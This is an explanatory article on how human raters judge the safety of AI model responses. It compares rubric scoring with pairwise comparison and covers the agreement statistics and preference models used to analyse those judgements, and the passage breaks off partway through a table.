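# Rubric scoring and pairwise comparison in human safety review of AI models: agreement, reliability and cost

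## The two review methods and how agreement is measured

Companies that build large language models pay people to judge whether the models' responses are safe. These raters may be crowdworkers, trained annotators or specialists such as psychiatrists. Developers hope to learn from these judgements how often a model gives unsafe responses, or whether a new checkpoint (a saved version of the model) is safer than an earlier one.

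Human safety reviews commonly use one of two methods. In rubric scoring, a rater judges one response at a time against written criteria and gives a label or a number for each criterion. In pairwise comparison, a rater sees two responses to the same prompt side by side and chooses the safer one. Raters will sometimes disagree under either method. The statistics for measuring how much they disagree come mostly from psychology, medicine and content analysis (the systematic coding of texts), where researchers faced the same problem decades before AI safety review began.

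### One request, judged both ways

Suppose a user writes: "My ex has moved and I still have some of her things. How do I find her new address?" The writer may be honest, or may be a stalker. Checkpoint A lists people-search websites, explains how to look through property records, and adds a line about respecting her privacy. Checkpoint B declines to help find the address and suggests sending the things through a mutual friend, though one sentence of its answer mentions that people-search websites exist. One rater's records might look like this:

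| Variant | What the rater records | What the developer computes |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric, pass or fail | A: fail. B: pass | Violation rate |
| Rubric, severity from 0 (harmless) to 4 (grave) | A: 3. B: 1 | Mean severity, or a violation rate above some cut |
| Rubric, several criteria | A: help with locating 3, risk to her ignored 2, safer route missing 4. B: 1, 1, 0 | A mean for each criterion, or a violation rate under a combining rule |
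| Pairwise, forced choice | B | Win rate |
| Pairwise, tie allowed | B (or "equally safe") | Win rate under a rule for ties |
| Pairwise, strength of preference | B, by 2 on a scale that runs to 3 | Mean margin, or a win rate |

Real rubrics can be much longer. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists scored 360 model responses on eight five-point scales. Two scales covered safety (the severity and likelihood of potential harm), and the other six covered quality, including empathy and the correctness of the advice.

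The violation rate is the share of responses that raters judge to break the safety standard. Before calculating it, a developer has to decide what counts as a violation. If three raters label each response, the developer must choose whether one fail is enough or two are needed. A severity scale requires a threshold. If scores of 2 and above count, checkpoint A's answer about the ex is a violation and checkpoint B's is not; if scores of 1 and above count, both are. If there are several criteria, the developer also needs a rule for combining them, such as counting a response as a violation if it fails any safety criterion, even if its tone is kind. If 62 of A's 1,000 responses and 41 of B's 1,000 count as violations, the rates are 6.2% and 4.1%.

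A model's win rate is the share of pairwise comparisons in which raters choose its response, and it depends on how the developer counts ties. Suppose raters compare checkpoints A and B on 1,000 prompts, choosing B 400 times and A 300 times and calling 300 ties. B's win rate is 40% if ties stay in the total, 57% if the developer discards them, and 55% if each counts as half a win. All three are defensible, so a reader can't tell from "57%" alone how the developer counted ties. Forced choice avoids this problem by making raters pick a response even when they see no difference, but some of their choices are then close to random. With more than two checkpoints, developers can fit a Bradley–Terry model, which combines the pairwise results into one strength score for each checkpoint.

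Rubric scores contain information that pairwise choices do not. An analyst who sees that a rater gave A a 3 and B a 1 can infer that the rater thought B safer, but can't recover the scores from a choice of B. The rater would also have chosen B if both checkpoints had explained how to find the address and B had been vaguer, and the record would be the same. Splitting the tie option into "both safe" and "both unsafe" recovers a little of the lost information, but only for tied pairs.

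### Reliability, validity and independent judgement

Reliability is the extent to which repeating the review with other raters would give the same result. Validity is the extent to which the result reflects the safety property the developer wants to measure. Agreement statistics help assess reliability. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for CL*, state the assumption behind them, which is that data are reliable if coders can be shown to agree on the categories. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these statistics for language research, states that agreement establishes consistency but does not establish validity.

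Raters can easily agree without their judgements being valid. A rubric could tell them to fail any response that contains the phrase "people-search website". They would agree almost perfectly, but they would fail checkpoint B's refusal and pass an answer that taught the user to read location data from the woman's photographs. In pairwise comparison, hurried raters who all pick the shorter response will also agree closely. James notes that tight deadlines push people towards superficial judgements and may inflate agreement. Low agreement is ambiguous too, since raters may split over the ex's address because the criterion is badly written or because the request could reasonably be judged either way.

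Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, set conditions for the judgements used to calculate an agreement coefficient. They ask for different people who follow the same instructions, work independently, and judge a random sample of the material. The raters should also be "common enough to be found elsewhere", a condition that hand-picked safety reviewers fit poorly. A developer's three most experienced policy staff may agree closely, but an outsider would still not know how a different panel would have judged the same material.

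Raters' labels are independent only if the raters don't discuss the responses before labelling them. Krippendorff's *Intercoder agreement with ATLAS.ti*, a guide for users of a text-analysis program, tells coders not to communicate about the task at all. Many review teams, for sensible reasons, discuss each hard response and settle on one label. That label may be better than any single rater's, because somebody noticed the sentence about people-search websites that the others skimmed past, but it may also be the view of whoever argued hardest. A single label for each response leaves the team with no way to measure agreement, and a kappa calculated from votes that people revised after the discussion would partly measure persuasion. Virginia Tech's *Path A — Inter-Rater Reliability*, a teaching page, recommends setting aside a fresh batch that the coders label separately before any discussion.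 Similarly, the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study spent 90 minutes practising on held-out examples and arguing over them, then scored all 360 responses alone. To measure the reliability of the consensus procedure itself, a developer could convene a second panel and compare the two panels' settled labels.

### Raw agreement and kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items on which raters give the same judgement. Most readers understand it immediately, but it depends on how many answers the raters could choose from. Two raters who choose at random will agree, on average, on half of the items when they must pick A or B, a third when they can also call a tie, and a seventh when they use a seven-point preference scale. Hayes and Krippendorff add that 0% agreement is not a meaningful reference point, because raters would reach it only by disagreeing on every item, which is hard to do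 without coordinating.

Jacob Cohen, a psychologist, published the standard correction in 1960. Write Pₒ for the observed raw agreement and Pₑ for the agreement that chance would produce. Then

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₑ is the sum, across all labels, of the share of items to which the first rater gave the label multiplied by the share to which the second rater gave it. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as their label frequencies alone would produce, and negative when they agree less often than that. The correction can change which of two reviews looks better. Raw agreement of 70% on evenly split forced choices gives a kappa of 0.40, and so does raw agreement of 60% when raters use A, B and the tie equally often.

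For pairwise data, kappa depends on how the analyst codes the choices. Suppose two raters agree on 90% of pairs and each chooses the newer checkpoint's response in 90% of them. If the analyst codes each choice as "older" or "newer", chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 and kappa is 0.44. If the analyst codes the same choices as "response 1" or "response 2", with the numbers assigned by coin toss, chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.80. The coin-toss coding seems fairer when raters do not know which checkpoint wrote which response, because a rater who chose without reading would pick the newer one about half the time. A pairwise kappa is hard to interpret unless the coding is reported.

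### When violations are rare

The choice of agreement statistic matters most when reviewers are looking for rare events, as safety reviewers often are. For example, two raters might review 1,000 responses from one checkpoint and each flag 20 as violations, with 10 responses flagged by both.

| | Rater 2 flags | Rater 2 passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 flags | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Rater 1 passes | 10 | 970 | 980 |
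| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

If two raters each flag 20 of 1,000 responses and differ on 20, their raw agreement is 98%. Chance agreement is 0.02² + 0.98² = 0.9608, because two people who each pass nearly everything will mostly pass the same responses. Kappa is therefore (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.49. If each rater instead flags 500 responses and they still differ on 20, raw agreement is again 98%, but chance agreement drops to 0.50 and kappa rises to 0.96.

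Some statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and Kilem Gwet, a statistical consultant, proposed a coefficient called AC1 to avoid it. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, starts from the idea that raters agree by chance only when at least one of them is guessing, and that they guess on only some of the items. For two labels, he puts the probability that they agree, given a guess, at one half. He estimates the probability of a guess from how evenly the raters use the two labels: 4π(1 − π), where π is the average share of items that they flag. That quantity is 1 when they flag half of everything and shrinks towards 0 when they flag almost nothing. Multiplying the two gives the chance term:

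AC1 = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), with Pₑ = 2π(1 − π)

In the rare case, π is 0.02, so Pₑ is 0.0392 and AC1 is about 0.98. On the balanced set, AC1 is 0.96, the same as kappa. A developer can therefore truthfully report chance-corrected agreement on the 1,000 responses in the rare case as 0.49, using kappa, or about 0.98, using AC1.

The argument for AC1 is that kappa can fall even when raters are no less accurate. Gwet shows that if raters are equally good at recognising violations and safe responses, and err independently, their raw agreement does not depend on how common violations are, but kappa approaches zero as violations become very rare or very common. His equations give two such raters, each right 95% of the time, a kappa of 0.81 when half the responses are violations and 0.25 when 2% are. A developer who moves the same raters from adversarial prompts to ordinary traffic would see kappa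 drop and might wrongly blame the raters.

But the flags have got worse. With 20 real violations in 1,000 responses, a rater who is right 95% of the time catches 19 of them and also flags 49 of the 980 safe responses. The measured violation rate is 6.8% instead of the true 2%, and most of the flagged responses are safe. A kappa of 0.25 seems a reasonable description of those data, while AC1 for the same raters is about 0.89.

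If two raters each flag 20 of the 1,000 responses at random, without reading any, they share less than one flag on average. Kappa is then about 0, but AC1 is about 0.96. In Gwet's simulations, AC1 came within about 2% of the true reliability on average, while kappa fell 32% to 60% short. The simulations assume that every rating is either correct or picked at random, with each label equally likely. Safety raters mostly differ for other reasons, such as a stricter reading of the rubric, so it is unclear whether his results apply to them.

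In Gwet's own example, two raters classify 125 people as having or lacking a trait. They agree that 118 have it, and only one rater marks each of the other seven as lacking it. Raw agreement is 94.4%, but kappa is near zero. Gwet considers this a malfunction of kappa, since the raters clearly agree about most people. But if those seven marks were safety violations, they would matter most to a reviewer, and the raters did not agree on any of them.

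For rare violations, the four counts in the table are probably more useful than any coefficient. They show that each rater confirmed only half of the other's flags, and that the violation rate is 1% if both raters must flag a response and 3% if either flag is enough. They also show how little evidence there is, since the raters flagged only 30 of the 1,000 responses between them. With Gwet's variance formula, the 95% confidence interval for the kappa of 0.49 is roughly 0.30 to 0.68. James recommends such intervals for every published agreement figure.

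### Scales, missing ratings and strict raters

Plain kappa treats a disagreement between 3 and 4 on a severity scale as just as serious as one between 0 and 4. Weighted kappa, which Cohen added in 1968, gives partial credit for near misses. With linear weights, a gap of three points counts three times as much as a gap of one; with quadratic weights, nine times as much. Weighted kappa also suits strength-of-preference scales. If a safety scale counts scores of 2 and above as violations, weighted kappa still treats a 1 against a 2 as a near miss, even though only one of those scores counts toward the violation rate.

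Both forms of kappa need two raters who judge all the same items. Large reviews rarely look like that, because the work gets split among dozens of people. Krippendorff's alpha, from the content analyst Klaus Krippendorff, copes with any number of raters, with gaps in the data, and with labels, ranks or numbers. It works from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same response, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole pool. Analysts choose how to score a disagreement: 0 or 1 for labels, the squared difference for numbers, and for ranks a distance that depends on how many ratings fall in between. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, sets out the counting step by step. Every pair of ratings within a response enters the sum, with weights such that a response with four ratings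 does not drown out one with two, and a response that only one person rated drops out. For two raters and two labels it reduces to

α = 1 − (n − 1) × d / (n₀ × n₁)

where n is the total number of ratings, d the number of responses on which the raters differ, and n₀ and n₁ the numbers of passes and flags. The rare-violation table has 2,000 ratings, 20 disagreements, 1,960 passes and 40 flags, and alpha comes to 0.49, as kappa did.

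Alpha depends heavily on the choice of distance. In an example from Hayes and Krippendorff, five people rated 40 newspaper articles on a four-step scale for how competitive a political challenger looked. Alpha was 0.76 with the steps treated as ranks and 0.48 with them treated as unrelated labels, because most disagreements were by a single step.

Alpha and kappa give different results when one rater is stricter than another. Rater severity is a rater's steady tendency to score higher or lower than other raters. If two raters agree on 60 of 100 responses and each flags 50, kappa is 0.20. If one flags 30 and the other flags those 30 plus 40 more, they still agree on 60, but kappa rises to 0.31 even though they now differ systematically in where they draw the line. Hayes and Krippendorff criticize kappa for this, because it calculates chance agreement from each rater's own label frequencies.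 Alpha pools both raters' labels and is 0.20 in both cases. James describes alpha for two raters and plain labels as equivalent to Cohen's kappa, but the second case shows that the two can differ. Hayes and Krippendorff equate this form of alpha, in large samples, with Scott's pi, an older coefficient that also pools the raters' label frequencies.

### One rater's score and a panel's mean

For numerical scores the usual measure is the intraclass correlation, or ICC: the share of variance in scores that reflects differences between responses. In its most common form for a panel that scores everything,

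ICC for one rater = V(responses) / [V(responses) + V(raters) + V(residual)]

V(raters) is the variance from differences in raters' severity, and V(residual) is the remaining variance, such as that from one rater's particular dislike of one response. James lists the variants under their usual names. ICC(2,1) is the formula above, and it treats the raters as a sample from a larger population. ICC(3,1) treats them as the only raters of interest and omits V(raters), so it measures consistency and excludes differences in severity. ICC(1,1) is for the crowdwork arrangement in which each response gets a different random set of raters, so severity can't be separated from the residual.

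Analysts estimate these quantities with an analysis of variance. *Quality, Readability, Understandability, and Actionability of AI Chatbots’ Responses to Dental Patient*, a study in which three evaluators scored chatbots' answers, gives the working formula for n responses and R raters:

ICC(2,1) = (MSB − MSE) / [MSB + (R − 1) × MSE + R × (MSR − MSE) / n]

MSB, MSR and MSE are the mean squares between responses, between raters and for the residual. If one rater scores four responses 0, 1, 2 and 3 and a stricter rater scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4, the mean squares are 3.33, 2 and 0, so ICC(2,1) is 0.77 and ICC(3,1) is 1. Which ICC a developer should use to compare two checkpoints depends on which raters scored each one. The constant one-point gap between the raters doesn't affect the difference between the checkpoints' mean scores if both raters scored both checkpoints, but it shifts that difference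 by one point if each rater scored only one checkpoint.

An ICC also depends on how much the responses vary. With an error variance of 0.25 and a response variance of 1, the ICC is 0.80. If the same raters score nearly uniform responses, with a variance of 0.05, it falls to 0.17 because the responses differ less, even though the raters are just as precise. For much the same reason, kappa fell when violations were rare.

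Reviews seldom rest on one rater, and averaging several cancels part of their individual error. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the gain. If r₁ is the reliability of one rater's score, the reliability of the mean of k raters is

rₖ = k × r₁ / [1 + (k − 1) × r₁]

For the psychiatrists whom Jafari and colleagues recruited, the pooled ICC was 0.269 for one rater and 0.525 for the mean of three, exactly as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. The figures must match the prediction because, for these ICCs, applying Spearman–Brown to the single-rater formula gives the panel formula. Adding real raters is a better test. In *Better Together*, a study of a rubric for intelligence reports, the ICC of the panel mean was 0.498 with two raters and 0.897 with fifteen, close to the 0.88 that Spearman–Brown predicts from the two-rater figure.

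The two numbers measure different things, and reporting only the panel's figure makes the raters seem to agree more than they do. The formula also assumes that the raters' errors are independent. If every rater overlooks the same kind of harm, averaging does not remove the error, and the panel's mean is very reliable but wrong. Jafari and colleagues also object that when experts hold different views of good care, the average may be a position that none of them would defend.

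### Where the cut-offs come from

Papers usually describe these coefficients with adjectives taken from a handful of conventions. The statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch published the best-known set for kappa in 1977, with labels ranging from "poor" through "moderate" to "almost perfect". In 1994 the psychologist Domenic Cicchetti offered rules of thumb for judging psychological assessment instruments: below 0.40 is poor, 0.40 to 0.59 fair, 0.60 to 0.74 good, and 0.75 or more excellent. Krippendorff is stricter, treating an alpha of 0.80 as good and 0.67 as the lowest acceptable. He says people should not draw conclusions from data with a lower alpha.

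The standards differ in strictness because they serve different purposes. The adjectives for kappa describe how far agreement between raters exceeds chance. Hayes and Krippendorff consider that comparison irrelevant, since agreement can be well above chance while the data are still too noisy to use. They instead ask how far reliability can fall short of perfect before the data are unfit for the later analysis.

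Different scales can therefore give the same figure very different labels. The 0.49 from the rare-violation table is "moderate" to Landis and Koch, "fair" to Cicchetti, and unusable to Krippendorff. In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, the three-rater mean for patient safety had an ICC of 0.494. The study calls this poor because it uses Terry Koo and Mae Li's scale, on which values below 0.50 are poor, but Cicchetti's bands would have made it fair. *Prospective Field Validation of the START:AV in a Dutch Secure Youth Care*, which tests a risk-assessment tool, uses a scale that counts only values above 0.90 as excellent, chosen because it is stricter.

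AC1 has no agreed scale for interpreting its values, and using kappa's scale is a mistake that overstates agreement. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against doing so, and *Inter-rater reliability of stress signatures in exfoliated primary dentition* notes that AC1 is generally higher than kappa. In *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, for example, one pair of clinicians who diagnosed schizoid personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757, which are "moderate" and "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale for kappa.

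Hayes and Krippendorff suggest a more useful procedure, in which researchers choose a minimum alpha in advance and estimate the risk of falling below it. They resample the ratings 10,000 times and count how often alpha is below the minimum. For the newspaper articles, alpha was 0.76, with about a 1% probability that the true value was below 0.70 and about a 95% probability that it was below 0.80. Whether these ratings are reliable enough therefore depends on what the researcher needs them for. A safety team that uses raters to pick out responses for a second look can accept a lower minimum than one that will release a checkpoint because its violation rate was half a point lower.

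## What measurement theory predicts

A simple model describes what happens when a rater puts a number on a response:

score = response quality + rater severity + noise

Quality here means how harmful the response really is, on the same 0-to-4 scale as before, so lower is better. The model treats rater severity as a fixed amount and everything else, such as a rater skimming a sentence, as noise. It shows why pairwise comparison avoids a serious error in rubric reviews and how a developer can avoid the same error with a rubric.

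### How different raters create a false difference

Suppose the responses of checkpoint A have a mean harm of 1.5 and those of checkpoint B a mean of 1.2, so B is safer by 0.3. A strict rater adds 0.5 to every score and a lenient rater subtracts 0.3. Leaving out noise, the results depend on who scores what:

| Who scores | A's mean | B's mean | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient rater scores A, strict rater scores B | 1.2 | 1.7 | −0.5 |
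| Strict rater scores A, lenient rater scores B | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Strict rater scores both | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| Lenient rater scores both | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

If the lenient rater scored A in March and the strict rater scored B in June, the developer would conclude that the new checkpoint was worse. Scoring more responses would not remove this error. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1, 500 responses per checkpoint give the difference a standard error of about 0.06, so the false difference would be about eight standard errors from zero.

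Adding raters reduces the false difference between checkpoints, but slowly. If severity has a standard deviation of 0.5 across raters and a separate panel scores each checkpoint, the false difference has a standard deviation of about 0.7 with one rater per panel, 0.3 with five and 0.16 with twenty. Hiring specialists doesn't remove the problem, since psychiatrists differ in severity too. A cheaper remedy is to draw all the raters from one pool and randomly assign them responses from both checkpoints. Differences in severity then add noise but don't bias the comparison toward either checkpoint.

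Differences in rater strictness also distort violation rates. Suppose a neutral rater's scores for a checkpoint follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and scores above 2 count as violations. The neutral rater would report a violation rate of 16%. A stricter rater who scores the same responses 0.5 higher would report 31%.

### Why severity cancels

In a pairwise comparison, one rater judges both responses. Write q for a response's harm, s for the rater's severity and e for noise. The rater chooses B as the safer response when A seems more harmful, which happens when

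(q_A + s + e_A) − (q_B + s + e_B) = (q_A − q_B) + (e_A − e_B) > 0

The rater's severity, s, cancels out in a comparison, so a rater who finds everything alarming and one who finds almost nothing alarming will make the same choice, apart from noise. The psychologist Louis Thurstone described the same effect with handwriting samples in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). Someone who looks at two samples in a generous mood sees more excellence than usual in both. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) list this as one benefit of comparison and note that raters' biases can also change over time.

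But s also drops out if the same rater gives both responses a rubric score and an analyst subtracts one score from the other. The result is the same expression, as the last two rows of the table show. So part of the advantage of pairwise comparison comes from having one rater judge both responses, which pairwise comparison requires and a rubric review only allows. If an experiment assigns different rubric raters to each model and finds that pairwise comparison works better, part of the difference comes from how it assigned the raters.

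A rater's severity cancels less completely with a rubric than with pairwise comparison, because the rater's standard has to stay the same between the two scores. Someone who scores A on Monday and B a month later, after reading hundreds of worse responses, may be applying a different standard by then. Mixing the two checkpoints' responses in random order spreads this drift over both. Also, if the scale stops at 4, a strict rater who would put two responses at 4.2 and 4.8 has to give both a 4, although the same rater could easily say which was safer.

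Rater severity cancels exactly only when checkpoints are compared by mean score, so it still affects comparisons of violation rates. If the neutral rater from the earlier example gives checkpoint A a mean score of 1 and checkpoint B a mean of 0.5, the violation rates are 16% and 7%, a gap of 9 points. A rater who is stricter by 0.5 would produce rates of 31% and 16%, a gap of 15 points. B is safer by either rater's scores, but the size of the improvement depends on who did the scoring.

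Neither method corrects for a rater who is harsh about only one kind of content. If a rater is harsh about privacy and relaxed about everything else, and only A's response reveals an address, the harshness counts against only A.

### From choices to a scale

Thurstone wanted to measure qualities for which no ruler exists, such as the excellence of handwriting. He supposed that a sample's apparent excellence fluctuates around a typical value each time somebody looks at it, and that people choose whichever sample seems better at that moment. Samples that are far apart then produce nearly unanimous choices, and close ones produce split choices, so an analyst can work back from the split to the distance. His law is

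S₁ − S₂ = x × √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

S₁ and S₂ are the two samples' positions on the scale, and σ₁ and σ₂ measure how much the impression of each sample fluctuates. The correlation r is positive when the two impressions rise and fall together. The analyst finds x by looking up the share of choices that went to the first sample on a normal curve. Thurstone's simplest version, Case V, assumes that σ₁ and σ₂ both equal σ and that r is zero, so S₁ − S₂ = 1.41 × x × σ. If people choose the first sample 60% of the time, x is 0.25 and the samples are 0.36σ apart.

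A generous mood that affects both samples makes r positive and shrinks the square root, so the same distance produces more consistent choices. If two samples are half a σ apart, the better one wins 64% of the time when r is 0 and 69% when r is 0.5. Thurstone also described an opposite effect, called contrast, in which an unusually good sample makes the one beside it look worse. He thought this effect was slight for things as complex as handwriting. It might matter more in safety review, where a careless answer could look harmless beside a cruel one. Rubric raters can experience contrast too, when they read responses one after another.

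Most analysts now use the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each item has a positive strength λ, and

P(C beats B) = λ_C / (λ_C + λ_B)

Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, credits the mathematician Ernst Zermelo with first proposing the Bradley–Terry formula, for chess in 1929, and says it gives very similar results to Thurstone's Case V. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) collects other ways to derive the model and argues that it is the simplest one that meets some plausible constraints.

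The formula lets a developer combine two comparisons to predict a third. Suppose raters choose checkpoint C over B 60% of the time, and B over A 60% of the time. Odds of 60 to 40 mean C is 1.5 times as strong as B, and B is 1.5 times as strong as A. C is therefore 2.25 times as strong as A, and the formula predicts that C beats A in 2.25/3.25 of comparisons, or about 69%. Case V also gives about 69%.

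A team that compares each checkpoint only with the one before it can estimate the gap between the first and the last in this way, but the errors add up. With ten checkpoints, nine links separate the first from the last. If the team compares every checkpoint with one fixed baseline, at most two links separate any pair. Shah and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of comparisons, the total squared error grows at least with the cube of the number of items when raters compare them in a chain, but only with the square when raters use a common baseline or compare all pairs.

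### When the assumptions fail

Both models place every response at one point on one line, which implies that preferences are transitive. If C tends to beat B and B tends to beat A, then C must tend to beat A, and by a predictable margin. But safety has several dimensions, and raters weigh them differently.

Suppose checkpoint A's answers leak dangerous detail, B's are cruel to the user, and C's ignore signs that the user is in distress. Three raters rank them from safest to least safe:

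| | Safest | Middle | Least safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1, who minds neglect most | A | B | C |
| Rater 2, who minds leaks most | B | C | A |
| Rater 3, who minds cruelty most | C | A | B |

Each rater is consistent, but two of the three choose A over B, two choose B over C, and two choose C over A. A Bradley–Terry fit gives the three checkpoints equal strength and predicts an even split for every pair. A developer who saw only these strengths would conclude that the checkpoints were equally safe and miss the raters' disagreement about which harm is worst.

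Split panels can do this without any cycle. In an example from Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper, which Bradley retells, two judges compared roast pork from pigs on three diets. One judge chose the first diet's pork in 1 of 10 comparisons and the other chose it in 7 of 10. The pooled result, 8 of 20, suggests a mild dislike that neither judge had. Thurstone thought it safe to pool a group's judgements as long as the group was not "split in some curious way" over particular features of the samples. A safety panel of security engineers and counsellors may well be split like that, so it would be sensible to fit the model to each group separately before pooling them.

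Bradley recommends testing the fit against a looser model that gives each pair its own win probability. In his experience with food and consumer products, Bradley–Terry usually fits. When it doesn't, one or more items often have a characteristic that the others lack, and a leaked address would be such a characteristic. But the test can detect a poor fit only if the comparisons form a closed loop. Bradley–Terry fits two checkpoints perfectly whatever the raters choose, and it fits the 60% chain perfectly until somebody compares C with A directly. If C then won only half the time, the developer would know that a single line could not represent the results.

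The usual calculations also treat every choice as independent, but a thousand choices by ten raters are not. If two of the raters always pick the shorter response, they repeat that habit across 200 pairs, and a confidence interval that assumes 1,000 independent judgements will be too narrow. Raters may also favour whichever response they see first. Bradley mentions a 1952 analysis that allows for this, and developers can reduce the bias by randomizing the order.

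### What a choice leaves out

A forced choice doesn't record how much safer the winner was, so a win rate can favour the checkpoint with more violations. For example, a rater might score two checkpoints, A and B, on 100 prompts, where a score of 2 or above counts as a violation. On 75 prompts, A's response gets a 1 and B's gets a 0. On the other 25, A's gets a 0 and B's gets a 4. Pairwise raters with the same opinions would choose B as safer 75% of the time, even though B's violation rate is 25% and A's is zero.

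Thurstone's method recovers some of this information when many people judge the same pair, because larger gaps produce fewer dissenting choices. It stops working once everyone agrees, because an even larger gap would produce the same unanimous result. It also works only if raters' impressions of different items fluctuate by similar amounts. In an example from *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, judges prefer B to A and C to B equally often, 71% of the time, although the second gap is one and a half times the first. Part of the difference is hidden because their impressions fluctuate more for the later samples. Ambiguous responses could have the same effect in a safety review.

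Pairwise comparisons also don't measure the absolute level of harm. In Thurstone's model, adding the same amount to every item's harm leaves every win probability unchanged. Two checkpoints with mean harms of 0.5 and 1.0 would produce the same win rate as two with means of 3.0 and 3.5, other things being equal. Analysts have to choose a zero point by convention. Shah and colleagues make the qualities sum to zero, and Thurstone calls the origin arbitrary. Collecting more comparisons between the two checkpoints therefore won't show whether the winner is fit to release.

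Practitioners notice this too. Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *EvalAssist*, asked 15 IBM staff to write criteria for AI judges, both for rating outputs one at a time and for comparing them. One software developer pointed out that comparing a set of bad outputs would still produce "some ordering among them", which the developer considered irrelevant to judging the model. Seven of the 15 preferred rating outputs individually, four preferred comparison, and four said it depended on the task. One of the last group thought a rubric suited compliance and comparison suited finding the best output. The participants were instructing AI judges, and the tasks were summaries, office emails and answers to staff questions, so their preferences are weak evidence of how human safety raters would perform. The developer's point still applies to safety review, because comparison ranks outputs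 even when all of them are bad.

A developer can use pairwise comparison to estimate whether a checkpoint is safe in absolute terms by adding a reference point. For each prompt, specialists could write a response that only just meets the safety standard, and raters could compare each checkpoint's response with it. A checkpoint that usually loses to the reference is probably unsafe. Someone still has to judge against a written standard whether the reference response is acceptable.

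### Which method gives the better estimate

Scores contain information that choices leave out. Shah and colleagues point out that using this to argue that scoring always gives a better estimate assumes people are equally noisy at both tasks.

In their model, a score is the item's quality plus noise with variance σ_c², and a choice depends on the difference between two qualities plus noise with variance σ². They then ask how large the squared error would be in the worst case, using the best possible method of estimation. With n judgements spread evenly over d items, the error per item for scoring is

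σ_c² × d / n

For pairwise comparison, the error is σ² × d / n multiplied by a factor. The theorem gives only upper and lower bounds on this factor, which depend on how far apart the items may be relative to the noise. Since both methods' errors are proportional to d / n, making a review larger doesn't change which method has the lower error, once the review is large enough for the theorem to apply.

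Comparison is guaranteed to give the smaller error if σ² times the upper bound is below σ_c², and scoring is guaranteed to if σ² times the lower bound is above σ_c². The bounds are very far apart. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014), an earlier version of the work, gives explicit constants. Even in the most favourable case, these guarantee a smaller error for comparison only when the variance of the scoring noise is more than 80 times that of the comparison noise, and for scoring only when it is less than one five-thousandth of that of the comparison noise. Practically every real review will fall between these limits, where the theorem doesn't establish which method has the smaller error. The 2015 version leaves the exact boundary to future work.

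For two closely matched checkpoints, a direct calculation is more useful. Suppose one rater reads both responses and either scores them or chooses between them. If the noise is normally distributed and equally large under both methods, the choice carries 2/π, or about 64%, of the information in the score difference. With the same number of pairs, comparison therefore gives the better estimate only if the standard deviation of its noise is below about 80% of the standard deviation of the noise in the score difference. Neither this calculation nor the model of Shah and colleagues includes rater severity, which adds error to scoring when different raters score the two checkpoints.

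Shah and colleagues also used Amazon's crowdwork platform, Mechanical Turk, to measure the noise. They ran seven tasks with 100 workers each, and randomly assigned every worker to give numbers or compare pairs. They then turned the numbers into choices by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher, counting a tie as half an error.

| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring |
|---|---|---|
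| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 42% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% |

Workers made fewer errors when comparing than when scoring in six of the seven tasks, and they were faster in all seven. Differences in severity between workers can't explain much of this, because each converted choice came from two scores by the same worker. So people seem to be somewhat less noisy when they compare, even apart from the effects of the review's design. However, some of the gaps are small, and the rule for ties counts against scoring when workers favor round numbers. The tagline and search result tasks are the most like safety review because they have no correct answer, so "error" there means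 disagreement between workers. Comparison did slightly worse on one of these tasks and slightly better on the other.

Lower noise in single judgements did not always produce a better final estimate. When Shah and colleagues combined the answers of five workers at a time, the squared error for distances between cities was 0.168 with comparison and 0.330 with scoring. For piano notes, it was 0.444 with comparison and 0.508 with scoring. For spelling mistakes, where the two kinds of judgement were about equally noisy, scoring had a slightly lower error, at 0.350 against 0.358.

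The 2014 version advises trying both methods on a few items with known answers before choosing one. Safety reviewers rarely have such items, but they can make them. A developer could take a harmless reply to a man who wants his ex's address, add one sentence about searching property records, and count how often raters mark the edited reply as worse under each method.

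## Experiments that judge the same outputs both ways

Shah and colleagues' workers judged piano notes and taglines, which are very different from a model's answers. Later studies had people both score and compare machine-written text, mostly chatbot answers and translations. Raters agreed with each other only a little more, or no more, when they chose between two outputs than when they scored them. The output with the higher score was also often not the one people chose in a pairwise comparison. None of these studies varied the method while raters applied a safety rubric, so the results apply only partly to safety review.

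### Turning scores into preferences

A kappa for scores and a kappa for choices describe agreement about different things, so comparing them directly is misleading. Suppose two raters score three pairs of responses from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent):

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Implied preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | A: 4, B: 2 | A: 5, B: 3 | Both prefer A |
| Pair 2 | A: 3, B: 4 | A: 4, B: 3 | B against A |
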